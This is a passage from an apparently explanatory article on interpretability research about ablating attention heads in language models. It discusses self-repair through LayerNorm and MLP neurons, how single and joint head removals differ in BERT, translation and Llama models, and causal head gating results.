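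Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the lost direct effect.

On the tokens where one last-layer head of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, resampling the head's output reduced the residual stream's norm 90.66% of the time, mean ablation 98.75% and zeroing 100%. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been adding to it. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed during the test.

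Rushing and Nanda estimate that the final normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, with the figure for each token limited to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair. The two shares would be equal only if self-repair restored the whole direct effect, which it usually doesn't. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

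This part of self-repair can't explain preserved accuracy on a multiple-choice test. In models that use RMSNorm, such as Llama, the final divisor is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Changing it scales all the logits by the same factor, which can change the loss but leaves the same option with the highest logit.

MLP neurons can change how much removing a head affects the logits. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In LLaMA-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested. The neurons involved vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

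Later layers have less to restore when a head with a small output is removed, because the head's direct effect can't exceed the length of its output times a factor that depends on the token and the residual stream. This makes self-repair less of a concern for a single small-output head than for the heads with large direct effects that Rushing and Nanda studied. But if an experiment zeroes more than a hundred heads, their combined effect may be large enough for later components to restore a substantial part of it. Even if accuracy is preserved, the zeroed heads may have contributed to answers that the rest of the model could also reach without them.

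Stopping later heads from reacting can expose hidden contributions. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that Qwen3-1.7B needs to retrieve facts from long texts. They replaced each head's output with its output on a text containing a different answer, while holding the outputs of later attention blocks at their original values. By this test, 29 of 448 heads were critical and 407 were replaceable. Removing the few highest-ranked heads together made retrieval collapse, while removing the same number of random heads left it nearly perfect. Later MLPs can still compensate, so this method may miss some contributions.

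### Removing heads one at a time and together

In 2019, Michel and colleagues made the earliest large comparison of removing heads one at a time with removing several together. Besides BERT, they studied an English-to-French translation model whose encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 96 attention heads. They zeroed each encoder head alone and measured the change in BLEU, a score out of 100 for similarity to human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 removals caused a statistically significant change, and half of those raised the score.

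Reducing a layer to its best head was often harmless too, and it caused no significant loss in any BERT layer. But in the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer, keeping only one head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points.

Michel and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively from the entire model, starting with those that scored lowest on their gradient-based measure. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable loss in performance, but removing more caused a sharp drop. Ordering the heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave worse results than ordering them by the gradient score.

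Michel and colleagues' encoder results show that the effects of removing heads one at a time can badly mispredict the effect of removing many together. The 96 individual changes add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU points, which would imply that the model translates better without any of these heads. When they removed 80% of the heads, the score fell by about 6 points, to around 30. Some of the individual changes are noise, but noise can't explain the difference between the predicted gain and this loss.

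### Heads that matter only when others are missing

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested how a head's role depends on the others by fitting a gate to every head at once. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output, so a gate of 0 has the same effect as zero ablation. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the gates to make the correct text more probable. They fitted the gates once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0.

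- A facilitating head helps with the task, so its gate stays high under both pressures.
- An interfering head harms performance, so its gate stays low under both.
- An irrelevant head has a gate that follows the pressure, high in one case and low in the other.

They fitted gates for four Llama 3 models on three types of task, with ten random starting points for each combination. In a typical run, about 63% of heads looked irrelevant for questions about syntax and 65% for common sense, but only 39% for maths. But many of these heads changed roles between runs. The table shows how often heads in Llama-3.1-8B were facilitating (a facilitation score of at least 0.5).

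| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Maths | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Across all the tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. Nam and colleagues conclude that several sets of heads with little overlap can each support the same task. A head that looks irrelevant in one run can look essential in another, depending on which set the run keeps.

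Some of the variation may instead come from imperfect fitting, and "at least one run" is easier to satisfy with more runs. But the runs overlapped more than they would by chance. On the syntax task, about 26% of heads were facilitating in an average run. If each of the ten runs had picked that many at random, about 95% of heads would have been picked at least once, well above the 68.5% in the table. The experiment didn't record output norms, so it doesn't show whether the heads that changed roles had small outputs.

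### Why harmless removals may not add up

Suppose a loss $L$ depends on a gate for each head, with every gate at 1 in the intact model. To second order, removing a set of heads changes the loss by

$$\Delta L \;\approx\; \sum_h \Delta L_h + \sum_{a<b} H_{ab}$$

Here $\Delta L_h$ is the change from removing head $h$ alone, and $H_{ab}$ measures the interaction between heads $a$ and $b$. Testing heads one at a time measures only the first sum. The second grows much faster as more heads are removed because it has one term for every pair. Removing 12% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads means removing 123 heads, which form 7,503 pairs. If each head alone raised the loss by 0.0005 and each pair added 0.0001, the first sum would be 0.06 and the second 0.75. In a real model, some interactions are negative and offset others, so the total change can also be smaller than the first sum.

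Accuracy can hide damage even if the heads' effects on the logits simply add. Suppose the correct option's logit leads by 1.5 and two heads each contribute 1 to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer is still correct and both heads look dispensable. Removing both puts another option ahead by 0.5.

Backup heads are a harder problem for a ranking by output norm. Suppose head A normally supplies a fact, and head B in a later layer supplies it only when A hasn't. B then has a small output norm in the intact model. Removing either head alone does little or no harm because the other supplies the fact. A list of removable heads based on either single removals or norms in the intact model could therefore include B, but removing both heads would lose the fact.

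The method Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used partly protects against this, because it scores each head after zeroing heads in earlier layers. If zeroing head A made head B active, B's output norm would rise and the method would be more likely to keep it. An engineer who zeroes heads from a list made in advance does not have this protection.

Their benchmark results also include the effects of interactions among the zeroed heads, because they zeroed those heads all at once. Removing a set of heads can be harmless even if removing each one alone would not be, for example when their contributions cancel. A successful joint test therefore shows that the model can do without that set of heads on those inputs, but showing that a particular head was inactive would require testing it separately.
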